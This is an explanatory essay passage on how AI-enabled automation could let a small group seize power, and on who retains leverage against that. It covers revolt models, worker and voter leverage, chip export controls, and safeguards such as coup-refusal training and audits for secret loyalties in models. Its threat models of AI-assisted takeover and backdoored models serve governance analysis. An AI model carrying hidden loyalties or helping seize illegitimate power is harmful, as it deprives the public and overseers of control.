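A grievance can also fade before people act on it. Ova assumes that people judge their income against what they are used to, and that this reference point moves part of the way towards their actual income each year. People who feel they have just lost a great deal are readier to gamble, because a further loss hurts them less. In this account, revolt is worthwhile only while the gap between what people are used to and what they have exceeds some threshold.

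Suppose income suddenly drops by eight times the threshold, and people adapt by 30% a year. The gap shrinks from 8 to 5.6, then 3.9, 2.7, 1.9 and 1.3, and falls below 1 in the sixth year. The chance to revolt lasts roughly nine years if people adapt by 20% a year, and roughly four if they adapt by 40%.

Ova adds that if each year's loss is below the threshold, a slow decline never makes revolt worthwhile, however far it goes. This doesn't quite follow from the equations, because people are still adapting to one year's loss when the next arrives. If they adapt to 30% of the remaining loss each year, the loss they haven't adapted to eventually builds up to more than three times the yearly loss, so the yearly loss would have to stay below 30% of the threshold. Very gradual automation could still stay within that limit, but a wave of layoffs probably wouldn't.

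The estimate of four to nine years is based on surveys about income and happiness, not on actual revolts. It assumes that willingness to revolt fades as quickly as people in those surveys adapted. Ova acknowledges not having counted the crises that passed without an uprising. People also seem to adapt to some losses much less than to others. Andrew Clark and colleagues found in 2008 that unemployed German men did not get used to being out of work, even after several years. If mass automation hurts people mainly by taking away their jobs, their anger may last longer than Ova estimates.

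State payments could also deter angry people from protesting. Ova notes that pensions and savings give people more to lose by revolting. People would face a similar risk if a government paid everyone an income and could cut off anyone who protested.

### Who has leverage now

The leaders of AI companies still need researchers and engineers. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and he was back as chief executive within days. Although that threat put a leader back in charge, employees have also restrained a company. In 2018 thousands of Google's employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let it lapse. AI workers can still act together in large numbers, and more than 1,100 of them signed a joint letter in July 2026. But signing a letter takes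 less sacrifice than resigning, and staff who own shares in their company have a reason to stay. Their leverage will also shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

Voters and officials don't need AI expertise to have influence. Voters can still replace the legislators who write the rules for AI companies, though many care more about prices than about a danger that may be years away. Officials decide which systems a government buys, and they can still refuse illegal orders.

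People who produce information have another possible source of bargaining power. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool the rights to their data and bargain over them with AI companies. The groups could demand payment or limits on how companies use the resulting models. They would need governments to confirm that joint bargaining doesn't break competition law. They would also have to stop companies from copying the material anyway, and they can't withdraw what models have already learned. Their bargaining power is therefore strongest where developers need new information, such as news or scientific results.

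Rival companies and governments would also lose if one group took control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could slow an elite abroad by stopping exports, although chips it already owned would keep working.

A quarrel within the elite can help the majority if one side needs allies. Some historians think this explains the spread of the vote better than fear of revolution does. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that rivalry within elites probably contributed, but argue that the threat of revolution mattered more in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Acemoglu's lectures also describe theories in which the rich gained from reform, such as one in which industrialists wanted a better-educated workforce. AI would weaken that motive, but it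 wouldn't stop powerful people from quarrelling. Hadshar worries that they would have less to quarrel about if AI made most of them richer, since many current elites might then accept losing influence.

### Safeguards agreed in advance

People with leverage today could use it to secure rules that would still hold after they lost it. Besides training AI systems to follow the law, Forethought recommends several such rules, which differ in who could undo them.

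| Safeguard | What makes it hold | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Models refuse to help with a coup | The developer's own rules and training | The developer, by retraining the model |
| Outsiders audit models for secret loyalties | A contract or law that gives them access to the model, its training data and its code | A developer that shuts the auditors out or hides a model from them |
| Several independent groups get the strongest models | Contracts or law | Whoever controls the computers that run the models |
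| No one person can command enough military AI for a coup | Law, and software that requires several approvals | A leader who controls both the law and the engineers |

Rules that companies write for themselves are the least binding. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models forbids them to help any group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic wrote the constitution and can change it, and it doesn't cover some of the company's specialised models. A law is harder to undo. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It doesn't require developers to share their strongest models or to let outsiders look for secret loyalties.

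Audits also work only if a company's leaders cannot evade them. Forethought therefore wants security measures that stop even senior executives from secretly altering a model or using a version without safeguards. Companies would also have to report how they use their computing power, since a hidden project would need a great deal of it. Hadshar considers audits useful but narrow, and warns that blocking one would-be ruler might only improve another's chances.

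She puts more hope in measures that help many people see what is happening. She thinks legislators, judges and investigative journalists should have AI as good as the government's, and the public should have reliable fact-checking tools. She distrusts plans to put all advanced AI development into a single project, even an international one, because whoever controlled it would have no rivals. She prefers an international body that hires several competing developers, modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

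Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to accept such limits now, because none of them knows who would end up in charge. Suppose a leader values ruling alone at 3, sharing power at 1 and living under somebody else's rule at 0. If five leaders have equal chances, trying to win everything is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to each, so all do better by agreeing to share. But a leader whose chance rises above one third does better by refusing. The leaders would therefore have to agree before any of them was clearly ahead, and the others would need enough power to enforce the agreement afterwards.
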